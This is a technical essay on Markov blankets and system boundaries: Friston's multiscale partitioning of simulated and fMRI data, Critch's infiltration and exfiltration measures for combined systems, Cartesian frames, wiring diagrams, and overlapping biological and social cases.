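In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr accept that neither condition implies the other. They explain that the principle was always meant only for blankets that arise from sparse coupling, and concede that early versions did not make this explicit. They suggest that suitable systems may be ubiquitous where interactions are short-range.

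Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, identify what makes the difference. In a linear model,

J = (Q − Γ)H,

where J contains the direct influences, Γ the strength of the noise and H the inverse of the covariance matrix. A zero in H means that two variables are independent given all the others. Q describes circulation, a flow around the steady state that leaves its probabilities unchanged. One-way influence creates circulation, as when the beam pushes the pendulums without their pushing back.

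Suppose no circulation links {e, s} with {a, i}. Then the part of J that describes the influence of i on {e, s} equals an invertible matrix times the corresponding part of H. The sparse-coupling rule sets this part of J to zero, so the corresponding part of H must also be zero, and {s, a} is a blanket. In fact, a alone screens i from both s and e. The steady state has the chain structure e – s – a – i, the same order that Palacios and colleagues built into their cells.

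This explains when sparse coupling works but not how often it does. In Aguilera and colleagues' weakly coupled models, removing the circulation meant, to a first approximation, cutting the direct influence of active states on the outside and of sensory states on the inside. Heins and Da Costa reply that if both circulation and statistical dependence are local, the unwanted terms will probably vanish in systems with many variables. They extend the argument to nonlinear systems in which the circulation between two states depends only on those two. They leave it to future work to check whether realistic models meet these conditions.

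In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) considers the derivations of Aguilera and colleagues largely correct but not fatal to the theory. He accepts that the usual formulation does not suit certain simple systems, and conjectures that a formulation based on whole paths through time would restore the theory's explanatory power.

A short calculation supports defining the blanket itself over paths. If time is divided into small steps, then under the sparse-coupling rule and with independent noise, the probability of each step is a product of four factors, one for each kind of state. The factors for e and s do not contain i, and those for a and i do not contain e. Multiplying over all steps gives one function of the histories of e, s and a, times another of the histories of s, a and i. The inside and the outside are therefore independent given the full histories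 of s and a, provided they were independent given the blanket at the start. For the pendulums, knowing the beam's whole movement removes the remaining dependence between them. This blanket is much larger, since it includes a membrane's whole history and not just its present state.

More recent work tends to assume the blanket instead of deriving it. According to De Vries, *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) derives the principle's main result from maximum caliber, a version of the maximum entropy method for whole trajectories, and the assumption that a blanket exists. Assuming the blanket avoids the objection for a single agent, but it does not help with E1, where the collective blanket is supposed to follow from the coupling.

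The calculation with histories also works for groups if we replace i with the collective interior, including the medium. The noise must again be independent, the interior and the outside must influence each other only through the outward-facing states, and those states must obey the sparse-coupling rule. The histories of those states then form an exact collective blanket. E2 can still break this blanket because it replaces detailed histories with slow averages, and the interior and the outside may not be independent given only those averages.

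## Procedures that search for blankets within blankets

De Vries's conditions apply to a group whose members we already know. The members aren't labelled in a brain scan, so an analyst has to find the systems before asking whether they share a blanket. Friston's 2019 monograph, *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, describes a procedure for finding systems at successive scales. It groups states into systems, summarises each system by a few numbers, and then groups the summaries.

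### Grouping and reducing

The procedure starts from J, the matrix of direct influences from the previous section. Each entry measures how strongly one state affects the rate at which another changes.

1. Turn J into a matrix A of ones and zeros, with a one wherever one state directly influences another.
2. Compute B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The three terms mark a state's parents, its children and its co-parents.
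3. Pick the most strongly connected state as an internal state. If the analyst wants several internal states, add those most closely coupled to the first.
4. Read their blanket from B. The internal states and their blanket form a "particle".
5. Repeat with the remaining states. A state cannot become internal if it belongs to an earlier particle or to that particle's own blanket. When no candidates remain, the leftover states form particles with no internal states.
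6. Discard all internal states. From each particle's blanket, keep only the combinations of states that fade slowly after a disturbance.
7. Treat these combinations as the states of the next level, work out their couplings from J, and return to step 1.

Friston bases the alternation of grouping and reducing on the renormalisation group, a method physicists use to describe a system at successive scales.

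### One round on a chain

Suppose each of the nine variables x1 to x9 moves over time towards the average of its two neighbours and receives independent noise of equal strength. The missing neighbours of x1 and x9 count as zero. J then has −1 on its diagonal and ½ in the entries for neighbouring pairs.

Influence runs both ways, so x2 and x4 are each a parent and a child of x3. x1 also influences x2, and x5 also influences x4, so x1 and x5 are co-parents with x3. The blanket of x3 in matrix B is therefore {x1, x2, x4, x5}, which is every variable within two steps of x3. With symmetrical couplings and equal noise, this blanket is larger than necessary, because x2 and x4 alone screen off x3 in the steady state.

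Step 3 leaves a tie, since x2 to x8 all have two neighbours. If we start with x3, the first particle is {x1, …, x5}. The variables x6 and x7 are within two steps of x5, so neither can be internal. We then choose x8, whose blanket is {x6, x7, x9}, and the two particles together include all nine variables. If we start with x5 instead, the first particle is {x3, …, x7}. Every other variable is within two steps of that particle, so there can be no second internal state. The same network thus contains two bounded systems or one, depending on how we break the tie.

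The rule in step 5 also excludes overlapping systems. The blankets of x3 and x7 are {x1, x2, x4, x5} and {x5, x6, x8, x9}. Both are valid and they share x5, but once we have picked x3, we can no longer pick x7.

To reduce the first partition, we discard x3 and x8. The remaining direct influences inside the first particle link x1 with x2 and x4 with x5. The sums x1 + x2 and x4 + x5 fade at a rate of 0.5, and the differences at 1.5. If we keep only combinations with a rate below 0.75, the first particle retains these two sums and the second retains x6 + x7.

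In the equations at the new level, x4 + x5 and x6 + x7 are coupled to each other, but x1 + x2 is coupled to neither. In the steady state of the original chain, however, x1 + x2 shares 0.26 bits of information with the other two sums, because it was connected to them through x3, which we discarded.

The monograph's equations avoid part of this problem by adding the average response of the internal states before discarding them. The slowest combination in the first particle then fades at a rate of 0.19 instead of 0.5, closer to the true 0.13 for these five variables in isolation. The shorter version above uses only the direct influences among blanket states, following the formula given for work on the brain in *Parcels and particles* (Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues, 2020).

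Dropping the fast combinations does much less harm here than losing detail from the blanket did in the two-coin-flip example. In full detail, x4 and x5 screen {x1, x2} from {x6, x7} exactly. After the reduction, x1 + x2 and x6 + x7 share only 0.004 bits of information given x4 + x5.

### Is there a blanket at the next level?

The procedure never tests for conditional independence. It reads blankets from zeros in J, which do not guarantee screening, as the pendulums on a beam showed. Friston and colleagues defend the step with a result about strongly damped systems, in which every state quickly returns to its resting value. Take one external state e, one blanket state b and one internal state i, all with damping κ. The entry of the inverse covariance matrix that must be zero for b to screen i from e is approximately

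[J(b, e) J(b, i) − J(e, b) J(i, b)] / 4κ,

where J(b, e) is the influence of e on b. As κ grows, this entry approaches zero. For the pendulums with a coupling of 1, raising κ from 1 to 10 lowers the remaining correlation from 0.2 to 0.0025.

Step 6 has the opposite effect, because it keeps the states with the weakest damping. The strength of the couplings matters only relative to the damping, and the reduction can lower both. In the chain, both fall by half. The procedure does not ensure this in general, so the argument for blankets at the first level does not automatically carry over to the second.

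### A simulated soup

The monograph's example simulates 128 "macromolecules" with 896 states in total. Each molecule has a position, a velocity and some chemical activity, and responds chemically only to molecules less than one unit away. In an initial analysis, Friston chose eight internal molecules by a different rule, taking those with the largest entries in the principal eigenvector of B, a standard measure of how central each member of a network is. Together with their blanket, these molecules formed a rod-shaped cluster with active molecules beneath a layer of sensory ones.

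The picture resembles a cell, but the rule would return eight internal molecules for any network of this size, including a random one. To show that the soup has an unusual boundary, Friston would have needed to compare it with other networks of the same size.

The recursive procedure then grouped the 896 states into 128 particles, the 128 into 18, and the 18 into 2. Only five of the 18 particles had internal states, and only one of the final two did. Friston set the number of internal states per particle in advance, with one at the first level, four at the second and one at the third. As the molecules move, their couplings change, so he averaged J over 64 time steps. He notes that the procedure is one of many possible ways to divide a system into particles.

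### Brain recordings

For the brain, Friston and colleagues used functional MRI, which follows neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. The data were 360 scans of one person, taken 3.22 seconds apart. The person looked at a fixed point, at stationary dots or at moving dots, sometimes while watching for changes in speed.

The team divided the images into 1,024 small parcels, each described by one number per scan, and fitted a linear model of how the parcels influence one another. They ruled out connections longer than 32 millimetres, measuring distance as if the two hemispheres lay on top of each other. They then removed the connections between two parcels, in both directions at once, whenever the data supported the model at least 20 times more strongly without them. This removed nearly 60 per cent of the connections. Every remaining influence runs both ways, so a blanket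 again includes everything within two steps.

| Level | Particles | Slow combinations kept | Typical time constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | about 1 second |
| 2 | 57 | 296 | longer, some about 10 seconds |
| 3 | 5 | 32 | 5 to 10 seconds |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | about 10 seconds |

A time constant measures how long a disturbance takes to fade. The 57 particles were roughly the size of the areas that anatomists distinguish by cell structure, and the five larger ones were roughly the size of lobes. Many particles covered matching regions in both hemispheres, which reflects the connections the model allowed between hemispheres. The first of the 57 had one internal state and 73 blanket states, and covered the primary visual cortex and nearby areas. One of the five consisted of a single sensory state.

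From one level to the next, the average time constant grew by a factor of 2.37 and the spatial extent by 2.13. Some slowing is inevitable, because the procedure discards whatever fades quickly. The ratio of the logarithms of these factors was 1.14. Friston and colleagues cite a value of 1.47 from recordings of mouse brains, but that study simply averaged over blocks of space, so a similar value would not be evidence for blankets. Friston and colleagues also extrapolated the trend from their four levels to much larger scales, and matched the results to a dinner party and an international conference.

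Statistical tests showed effects of the visual task at all four levels. One combination at the third level, centred on the visual cortex, followed the moving dots especially closely. The summaries therefore keep information about what the person saw, though averages over ordinary brain regions might keep it too. The team did not report comparing the results with those from scrambled data or another way of dividing the brain.

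At the fourth level, one combination grows instead of fading, so the linear model has no steady state and therefore no steady-state blanket. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that a real brain cannot sustain such growth and attribute the result to their linear approximation. They also carried the couplings up from the first level, though they mention that they could have re-estimated them from the data.

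They acknowledge that a different starting state, number of internal states or cut-off for fast combinations would give a different partition, and they call their own way of picking internal states "sensible but somewhat arbitrary". They had wanted a practical tool for dividing up brain images, but the question of uniqueness proved too difficult, so they present the work as a case study. One of their suggestions is to run many partitions and look for patterns of scaling that all of them share. That would help with these choices but would not test whether the blankets screen anything off.

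The procedure does return nested systems, since it moves each particle to the next level as a unit. It cannot return overlapping ones.

### Blankets that move

A flame keeps burning while its fuel changes, so a fixed set of variables is a poor boundary for it. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* presents an algorithm that labels every observed element at every moment as part of an object, its boundary or the environment. An element's label can change, but an element must belong to the boundary before it can pass from object to environment.

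The algorithm models the data with three groups of hidden summary variables, one for each label. It sets the direct influences between the object's variables and the environment's to zero, so that only the boundary connects them. Then it alternates between adjusting the labels and adjusting the influences until they fit the data, with a penalty for complexity. The reported result for each example is the best-scoring of at least ten runs.

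One test used Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls. A method with fixed blankets, based on the forces between the balls, always found one object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm most often labelled the swinging balls as the object and the resting balls as the environment. Balls counted as boundary only briefly, during a collision, so the boundary was usually empty. In the second most common solution, the resting balls formed the boundary between the balls swinging on either side.

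In simulations of a burning fuse, the object label followed the flame, and the boundary label marked the front and back of the burning zone. Some runs labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but they scored lower. The hidden variables for the environment tracked the flame's position better than those for the flame, which mainly tracked the release of heat.

These blankets apply to whole histories, like the path-based blankets in the previous section, and the algorithm assumes them from the start. A high score therefore shows that one labelling fits better than another, but not that a model with direct links between object and environment would fit worse. The algorithm is also unsuitable for prediction, partly because it assumes linear dynamics and because the labels drift towards chance once the data stop.

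The model can include several objects, each with its own boundary, in a common environment. In a simulation of particles that form a cell-like body, the algorithm could use up to 11 objects and used five. One was the disordered starting state, two were the membrane before and after it grew whip-like extensions, and two were a loose and a tight nucleus. No object represented the whole cell. Each element has only one label at a time, so it cannot belong to both a nucleus and a cell. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept switching between objects, which is as close as the algorithm comes to overlap.

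*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) extends this algorithm to product design, treating the surface of a cup as a blanket. The extended version also penalises boundaries that fail to meet the designer's requirements. In Possati's demonstration, these requirements largely determined the result when the data were weak, and they alone would determine it if the data were completely uninformative. The method still labels each location as inside, outside or on the boundary, so it does not allow nesting or overlap either.

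### Clustering first and testing afterwards

An analyst can also test for screening directly. One way is to cluster the variables by mutual information, divide each cluster into inputs, outputs and internal variables, and measure the leak

I(next internal state; next external state | current inputs, outputs and internal state).

If the leak exceeds a chosen tolerance, the analyst reduces the number of clusters and tries again. Unlike the procedures above, this one checks the blanket condition, but only for clusters produced by the first step.

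For example, two street lamps might respond to the same daylight. Each has a sensor, a memory that stores the sensor's previous reading, and a bulb that depends on the memory. Light and dark are equally common, and one changes to the other at one step in ten. The two memories always match, so they share 1 bit of information, while each memory shares only 0.53 bits with its own sensor at any moment. The clustering therefore joins the two memories before it joins either to its own sensor, and it never produces a cluster that consists of exactly one lamp.

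The two lamps together pass the test with no leak, because the sensors fully determine what the memories will store next. One lamp alone would pass for the same reason, so the test gives no grounds for treating the lamps as one system instead of two. Identical variables, which earlier interfered with joining two systems, here cause identical agents to merge.

Interaction also leads to merging. If two controllers draw on the same stock, the next state of each depends on what the other takes. With a tight tolerance, the search rejects them as separate systems and merges them. With a loose tolerance, it keeps them apart but also accepts worse boundaries. The search can also miss misplaced variables that rarely change. A variable that leaves its usual value once in a thousand steps has an entropy of only 0.011 bits, so it can pass any test with a tolerance above that, even when it is misplaced.

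The clustering step produces a tree of groups within groups, but a search that stops at the first successful number of clusters returns only one level of that tree. Testing every branch could reveal nested systems but not partly overlapping ones, because any two branches of a tree are either nested or separate.

### Choosing a scale or keeping several

*Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026) looks for the single scale of description at which the present state reveals the most about the next one, assuming all present states are equally likely. A learning algorithm then finds a network at that scale, and the network's tightly connected clusters are taken to be the systems. The draft argues that natural selection makes the best scale coincide with clean blankets, but it does not report an experiment. Even if the argument is right, choosing one scale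 leaves out the nested systems at the others.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes keeping many blankets, one for each process that helps to maintain an organism, such as metabolism, sensing or the assembly of new parts. An analyst would read them from a graph that shows each variable at successive times. These blankets can be nested or partly overlap, and not every one has to correspond to a real boundary. On the nine-variable chain, this approach could keep the blankets of both x3 and x7, which share x5. But the analyst must first choose which processes to examine, and even nine variables can form 510 different systems that leave at least one variable outside.

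## Inputs and outputs of a combined system

Critch's 2022 definition of a boundary, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the boundary into inputs and outputs, which finding a system's blanket doesn't do by itself. We can therefore use the definition to ask what happens to the inputs and outputs when two systems join.

### Critch's definition

Critch treats the world as a Markov chain and splits its complete state at each moment into four parts, leaving nothing out and counting nothing twice:

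- the interior V, which he calls the viscera;
- the active boundary A, which the interior mainly controls and which we can read as the system's actions;
- the passive boundary P, which the environment mainly controls and which we can read as the system's perceptions;
- the environment E.

In a thermostat, V could be the stored target temperature, A the heating switch, P the thermometer reading and E the rest of the house. If a prime marks the state one step later, the two measures at a single step are

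infiltration = I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′; V | A, P, E).

Infiltration is the information the environment adds to a forecast of the system's next interior and actions once we know the system's present state, including its perceptions. Damp that gets into the wiring and trips the switch is infiltration, while the house's effect on the switch through the thermometer is not. Exfiltration is information about the interior that leaves without passing through the actions, as when someone works out the target temperature from the device's faint radio signals. Critch combines the measurements from each time step by taking their average, discounted average or maximum. When both measures are low, he calls the boundary an approximate directed Markov blanket.

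For a living system, the interior and boundary must also make decisions that keep the boundary in place. Critch describes these decisions with a rule that predicts V′ and A′ from V, A and P. The rule does not use E, so it cannot be exact if there is any infiltration. If we measure its error as the average number of bits lost by using its probabilities in place of the true ones, as Critch suggests as one option, the smallest possible error at a given step equals the infiltration at that step.

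Low values of both measures don't guarantee a blanket in the earlier, static sense. The two sides may share information about the boundary's past, as the pendulums on a beam do, and neither measure includes it because nothing is crossing the boundary now. Both measures also depend on which histories we consider likely. If the environment never varies, every system has zero infiltration, however porous it is.

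### From output to internal traffic

Suppose one clerk in an office writes memos to a colleague, who writes letters to customers. A memo is an output of the first clerk and an input of the second, but it is internal to the office as a whole. The office's outputs are the letters. Its interior therefore consists of both clerks' interiors and the memos. De Vries likewise moves a group's inward-facing blanket states into the collective interior.

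In the simplest case, a message is a single variable that is both the sender's output and the receiver's input. Let X₁ stand for the interior and actions of member 1, X₂ for those of member 2, G for the complete present state of the pair, and E for everything outside the pair. The bounds below follow from Critch's definitions and the chain rule, but are not published theorems.

1. Member 1's environment consists of E and those parts of G that lie outside member 1. Moving these parts of G into the condition cannot raise the information that remains, so I(X₁′; E | G) is at most member 1's infiltration.
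2. In the same way, I(X₂′; E | G) is at most member 2's infiltration.
3. The pair's infiltration is I(X₁′, X₂′; E | G). By the chain rule, this is at most I(X₁′; E | G) + I(X₂′; E | G) + I(X₁′; X₂′ | G, E).

Hence

infiltration of the pair ≤ sum of the members' infiltrations + I(X₁′; X₂′ | G, E).

The last term is zero if the members' next states are independent given the whole present state, as they are when each member has its own source of noise. Infiltration of the pair is then at most the sum of the members' infiltrations. This holds whether we average over time, discount or take the maximum.

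The rule can fail when members share noise. At each step, let e be the result of a new fair coin flip in the environment, and let r be a random bit that arises during the step. Member 1's next state is r, and member 2's next state is r XOR e, which is 1 when r and e differ. Neither state alone carries information about e, so each member has zero infiltration. But the two states together determine e, so the pair has 1 bit of infiltration. The one-time pad in cryptography uses the same construction, with r as the key and r XOR e as the encrypted message.

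This failure depends partly on the length of the time step. If we look halfway through the step, r must already be somewhere. If it is in the environment, each member's next state depends on something outside it that did not come through its perceptions, so each has 1 bit of infiltration. These sum to 2 bits, and the rule holds again.

A different problem arises when the message sent and the message received are separate variables. In the earlier example of the passing lorry, noise reversed one spoken word in ten. The listener's infiltration is zero because the noise enters through the ears, a legitimate input. But for the pair, the received word is part of the interior, and the lorry alters it directly. The pair's infiltration is 0.47 bits, even though the speaker and the listener have independent noise.

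### Secrets and eavesdroppers

The members' exfiltrations can fail to add up to the pair's because of redundancy. Suppose both members hold the same secret bit and someone outside learns it without any message from either of them. Member 1's exfiltration measures what its interior adds once we know everything else. That includes member 2's copy of the secret, so member 1's exfiltration is zero. Member 2's is zero for the same reason, but the pair's is 1 bit.

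To see the general pattern, let Y be the next state of the environment and the pair's outward-facing perceptions, J the messages between the members, and C the present environment and outward-facing boundary. Then

exfiltration of the pair ≤ sum of the members' exfiltrations + net redundancy + I(Y; J | C).

The net redundancy of the two interiors about Y, given C and J, plays the same role here as in the static joint leak. The final term is the information that the outside obtains from the members' messages. If an outsider overhears a word meant for the partner, and the word is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", the speaker's exfiltration is zero because speaking is an output, but the pair's exfiltration is 1 bit.

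Conversely, a tight pair can have leaky members. Suppose each member holds an independent fair bit, and at each step the two interiors swap bits directly, without using any input or output. Each member has 1 bit of infiltration and 1 bit of exfiltration, but nothing enters or leaves the pair. We can usually produce such a case by cutting a well-bounded system through the middle and treating the halves as members.

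The table gives the values in bits per step. In the second row, the members share a new secret at each step.

| Example | Infiltration, each member | Infiltration, pair | Exfiltration, each member | Exfiltration, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared random bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared secret | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Word distorted on the way | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Word overheard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Interiors swap bits | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

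An analyst can remove the two failures that involve words by counting the spoken word as an output of the pair and the arriving word as an input. This works better for the lorry than for the static blanket, where including the arriving word did not stop the leak. Critch's measures condition only on the present, so before it arrives, the arriving word can't link the spoken word to the noise. However, the boundary then includes the pair's private conversation.

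### Garrabrant's objections

Scott Garrabrant, who studies mathematical models of agents, welcomed Critch's attention to direction, which he thought his own symmetrical approach had missed. But in the comments on Critch's post, he objected to treating the world as a set of physical nodes. He wanted interiors, boundaries and environments to be features of the world's state instead.

His post *Boundaries vs Frames* gives the reasons. Listing the world's basic objects divides up its possible states, so anyone who starts from such a list has already solved half the problem. Physics may supply a list for an animal, but not for a gene, a meme or an algorithm. Things that move, like the flame in the previous section, are also difficult. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* points out that a single fixed blanket for a jumping grasshopper would be very large.

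Critch replied that he also wants his concept to cover social boundaries, which are often hard to express in terms of particles. He suggested using "part" for a division of objects and "factor" for a division of the state space, and Garrabrant agreed. Critch's original post also says that the four components need not be distinct regions of space. The two therefore disagree more about where the variables should come from than about the concept.

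That question matters for combined systems because Garrabrant expects some useful descriptions to have no common set of underlying variables. A world of two coins shows the difficulty. One system is the first coin, with the second coin as its environment. Another is whether the coins match, again with the second coin as its environment. Each description accounts for the whole world exactly. But the first coin and the match together determine the second coin, so if we join the two systems, no environment remains.

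Garrabrant also objected to how the boundary is split into A and P. He would define the active part as the smallest part that contains all information flowing out of the interior, and the perceptive part as the smallest that contains all information flowing in. These parts together cover the boundary but may overlap. Critch answered that his wording, "primarily controlled by", allows an active feature to be slightly passive and vice versa. To assign each feature to one side, he would use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors to a joint result. Garrabrant accepted that this gives a clean split but doubted that the resulting categories are natural.

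Critch's rule can give a variable different roles at different scales. Suppose two paddlers each contribute 35 per cent of the control over a canoe's heading, the current contributes the other 30 per cent, and these shares add up. The heading is passive for either paddler alone, because 65 per cent of the control comes from outside that paddler, but active for the pair, who together have 70 per cent. Under Garrabrant's overlapping version, the heading would be both active and perceptive at each scale.

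### Cartesian frames

Another approach starts from choices instead of nodes. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) describe an agent with a table. Each row is an option of the agent, each column is a possible state of its environment, and each entry is the world that results. Two tables count as equivalent if deleting duplicate rows and columns makes them identical apart from labels.

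A frame C is a subagent of a frame D if we can build C in two steps. First, we define a game whose outcomes are the options of D's agent. As *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* explains, C's agent plays this game to help decide what D's agent does. C's agent chooses the row, and the column represents whatever else affects that decision. Second, we combine each outcome with each state of D's environment to find the resulting world.

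Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter illustrates this with a team, Alice and Bob, who can each press a button. Suppose the button rings a bell if the power is on. The team has two options, to press or not to press, and its environment has two states, power on and power off. In the game between Alice and Bob, the outcome is "press" if at least one of them presses. Combining this game with the power supply gives Alice's frame:

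| | Bob presses, power on | Bob does not press, power on | Power off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | rings | rings | silent |
| Alice does not press | rings | silent | silent |

Two of the original four columns, those with the power off, were identical. Bob's choice is part of the environment in Alice's frame and part of the agent in the team's frame, so its role depends on scale here too.

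The subagent relation is transitive. Suppose a player is a subagent of a team, and the team is a subagent of a club. Each state of the player's environment maps each of the player's options to a world. By the definition of a subagent, we can split this map into two steps, from the player's option to an option of the team, and from there to a world. Because the team is a subagent of the club, we can split the second step in the same way, through an option of the club. The map from the player's options to worlds can therefore also go through the club's options, so the player is a subagent of the club.

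Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two kinds of subagent. An additive subagent faces the same environment with fewer options, like a driver who has promised not to take the country road. A multiplicative subagent controls only part of a joint choice, like a team member, and *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* describes its options as less refined. Every subagent relation combines the two. The larger agent gives up some options, and then part of the remaining choice passes to the environment.

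Reassembling a team from its members' frames is harder. In Shah's original example, which has no power supply, Alice's and Bob's frames show only that someone else can also press the button. That person could be the other teammate or a third person, Charlie, so the two frames don't determine the team's frame. They do determine it if the worlds record who pressed the button, not just whether anyone did.

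These inputs work differently from Critch's. An agent observes a property if, for any two of its options a and b, it also has the option "a if the property holds, otherwise b". A team can therefore observe less than one of its members does. Suppose Alice can see the weather and Bob cannot, and the worlds record the weather and what each of them does. Alice can make her actions depend on the weather in any way she likes, but the team cannot choose every plan that depends on the weather, because some of those plans would require Bob to act differently in rain and sunshine. The weather becomes an input of the team only if Bob can find out about it too.

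Nesting is easy here because the theory describes which worlds the choices can bring about, not how probable those worlds are, so there is no independence to check and no leakage to add up. Garrabrant and colleagues leave combining frames with probabilities to future work.

### Wiring diagrams

Engineers often describe systems as boxes connected by wires. Vagner, Spivak and Lerman (2014) formalize this practice in *Algebras of Open Dynamical Systems on the Operad of Wiring Diagrams*. A box is a list of input and output ports, each with a type for the values it carries. To fill the box, we choose a state Q and two functions. One gives the rate of change of Q from Q and the inputs, and the other gives the outputs from Q alone.

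A wiring diagram places boxes inside a larger box. It connects each inner input to an inner output or to an input of the larger box, and each output of the larger box to an inner output. Every port has exactly one wire, and no wire may connect an input of the larger box directly to one of its outputs. The state of the larger box consists of the states of all the boxes inside it.

The standard example is two tanks of salt water, with Q₁ and Q₂ the ounces of salt in each. Tank 1 passes on a tenth of its salt per minute. Tank 2 returns 7.5 per cent of its salt per minute to tank 1 and sends 12.5 per cent out of the system. Taken separately, the tanks obey

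dQ₁/dt = −0.1Q₁ + (two inputs)

dQ₂/dt = −0.2Q₂ + (two inputs).

Each tank has one input from outside, at 1.5 ounces per minute for tank 1 and 3 for tank 2. The other input comes from the neighbouring tank. Connecting the pipes gives

dQ₁/dt = −0.1Q₁ + 0.075Q₂ + 1.5

dQ₂/dt = 0.1Q₁ − 0.2Q₂ + 3.

Counted separately, the two tanks have four inputs and three outputs in total. The combined system has two inputs and one output, because the two pipes between the tanks are now internal. In the long run, the tanks hold 42 and 36 ounces of salt, and 4.5 ounces enter and leave the combined system every minute.

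The method works at any number of levels. If we wire tanks into plants and the plants into a network, we get the same equations as if we had wired all the tanks together at once. Vagner and colleagues prove this for every wiring diagram of this kind.

Because the equations allow influence only through ports, the rules also make otherwise hidden infiltration and exfiltration visible in the diagram. If an outsider overhears a message, the speaker must have a second output port with a separate wire to the outsider, and this port appears on the larger box. Noise from a lorry must enter through an input of the larger box.

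Later work extends the approach to systems with no clear direction from input to output, such as systems that overlap or two objects that push against each other. *Double Categories of Open Systems* (2025) discusses systems that interact by sharing variables, and undirected wiring diagrams that connect them in more general patterns than end to end. The wiring can also change. In *Structured Active Inference (Extended Abstract)* (2024), one agent can manage another by controlling how the other connects to its surroundings.

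### Choosing the interface in advance

Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, bring many of these theories into one framework, including those of differential equations, automata and decision processes. They assume that a system interacts with its environment only through its interface. We would have to show that this is true of a blanket. Vagner and colleagues likewise describe an empty box as "nothing more than an interface", and whoever draws the diagram chooses its ports.

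Cartesian frames have the same limitation, because the analyst chooses the options and the possible worlds. Shah warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network. *Dynamic task delegation for hierarchical agents* (2024) builds hierarchies of agents from interfaces of this kind, but leaves finding them in living systems to future work.

*Unsupervised agent discovery* instead looks for agents in raw data. It treats all real boundaries as leaky, so the bounds on infiltration and exfiltration matter when we combine them. In a diagram with fixed ports, we assume there are no leaks, so there are none to add up.

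Such an assumption can fail in the tank example. Suppose salt also seeps through the wall of tank 1 into fresh water outside, at 5 per cent of the tank's content per minute. In the long run, the outlet then carries 3.33 ounces per minute instead of 4.5. The wiring diagram is still consistent and still predicts 4.5, so only a measurement would reveal the error.

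## Which of many overlapping boundaries count

In a wiring diagram, every box sits inside exactly one larger box, but living systems often share parts or belong to more than one whole. Several boundaries may then screen off the inside from the outside equally well, and we still have to decide whether any one of them marks where the system ends.

### Three cases without a tidy hierarchy

The Hawaiian bobtail squid hunts at night with the help of the bacterium *Vibrio fischeri*. A young squid draws the bacteria in from the sea and keeps them in a light organ, where it feeds them and kills competing species. Once they are dense enough, they glow, which hides the squid's silhouette from predators below. At dawn the squid expels up to 95 per cent of them, and the rest multiply again by evening.

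The squid and its bacteria share the nutrients and the oxygen level in the light organ. One could draw a Markov blanket around the squid, another around the colony and a third around both. The oxygen level would lie on the boundary between squid and colony but inside the boundary around the pair. The colony also belongs to the *Vibrio* population of the surrounding sea, which takes in the bacteria the squid expels every morning. That population therefore overlaps with the pair, although neither contains the other.

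Pregnancy is an even harder case. Ciaunica, Levin and colleagues (2024), in *Nested selves*, describe it as one self-organising system inside another, with two immune systems that must coordinate the exchange of resources and information. They propose that the two self-organising systems share Markov blankets. *The fetus/infant* treats the placenta as a blanket-like boundary for both mother and foetus, replaced after birth by the skin and the mother's breast. *The maternal–fetal communicatome* lists other things mother and foetus share, including coupled heart rhythms, immune signals and exchanged cells that can persist for decades.

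*The Placenta and the Integration of Mother and Fetus* (Oxford University Press) reports several researchers' more radical conclusion that mother and foetus have no separately delineated anatomies, immune systems or physiologies. They regard the pregnant mammal as a "gravida", a temporary stage of the life cycle.

We can model a pregnancy with the undirected chain of nine variables. Let x1 and x2 be the foetus, x3 the placenta, x4 to x6 the mother's body and x7 to x9 her surroundings.

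| System | Markov boundary |
|---|---|
| Foetus | {x3} |
| Foetus and placenta | {x4} |
| Mother | {x3, x7} |
| Mother and placenta | {x2, x7} |
| Mother, placenta and foetus | {x7} |

All five boundaries screen exactly, so screening cannot tell us whose organ the placenta is.

The third case is a person who belongs to both a family and a firm. *An Active Inference Account of Touch and Verbal Communication in Therapy* holds that organisations, societies and nations all have Markov blankets. *Variational ecology and the physics of sentient systems* compares an employee who deals only with colleagues to an internal state of the institution, a receptionist to a sensory state, and someone who issues press releases to an active state.

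Let the family be {x2, x3, x4} and the firm be {x4, x5, x6}, where x4 is a person who belongs to both. If we count a system's blanket as part of the system, x4 lies on the boundary of each group, because it is the only link between them. The person's own blanket is {x3, x5}, one relative and one colleague. A partition that gives each variable a single label (inside, boundary or outside) can describe either group but not both.

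### Many boundaries, selected by the question

In *Multiscale integration*, Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2019) accept many boundaries for cognition at once. They argue against the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who confines cognition to what lies between the sensory receptors and the motor signals in the spinal cord.

1. A thing exists separately only if it is conditionally independent of its surroundings to a robust degree, so it must have a Markov blanket.
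2. Cells, organs, organisms and organisms together with their niches all meet this condition.
3. Free energy minimisation connects these levels, so a blanket at one level does not cut a system off from the others.
4. No boundary is therefore privileged in general. The phenomenon and the researcher's interests decide which one is relevant.

Mental arithmetic depends mainly on the brain, walking on the body, and driving on the surroundings. Ramstead and colleagues also borrow an example from biology, in which the part of a leaf that an insect eats belongs to both the insect and the plant. A researcher could model the leaf and the insect as one system.

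The argument needs a threshold for "robust". Without one, it implies that all 510 systems we can form on the chain exist, including the scattered set {x1, x5, x9}. The noisy coins are also a problem for premise 2, because good blankets around the parts do not guarantee a good one around the whole.

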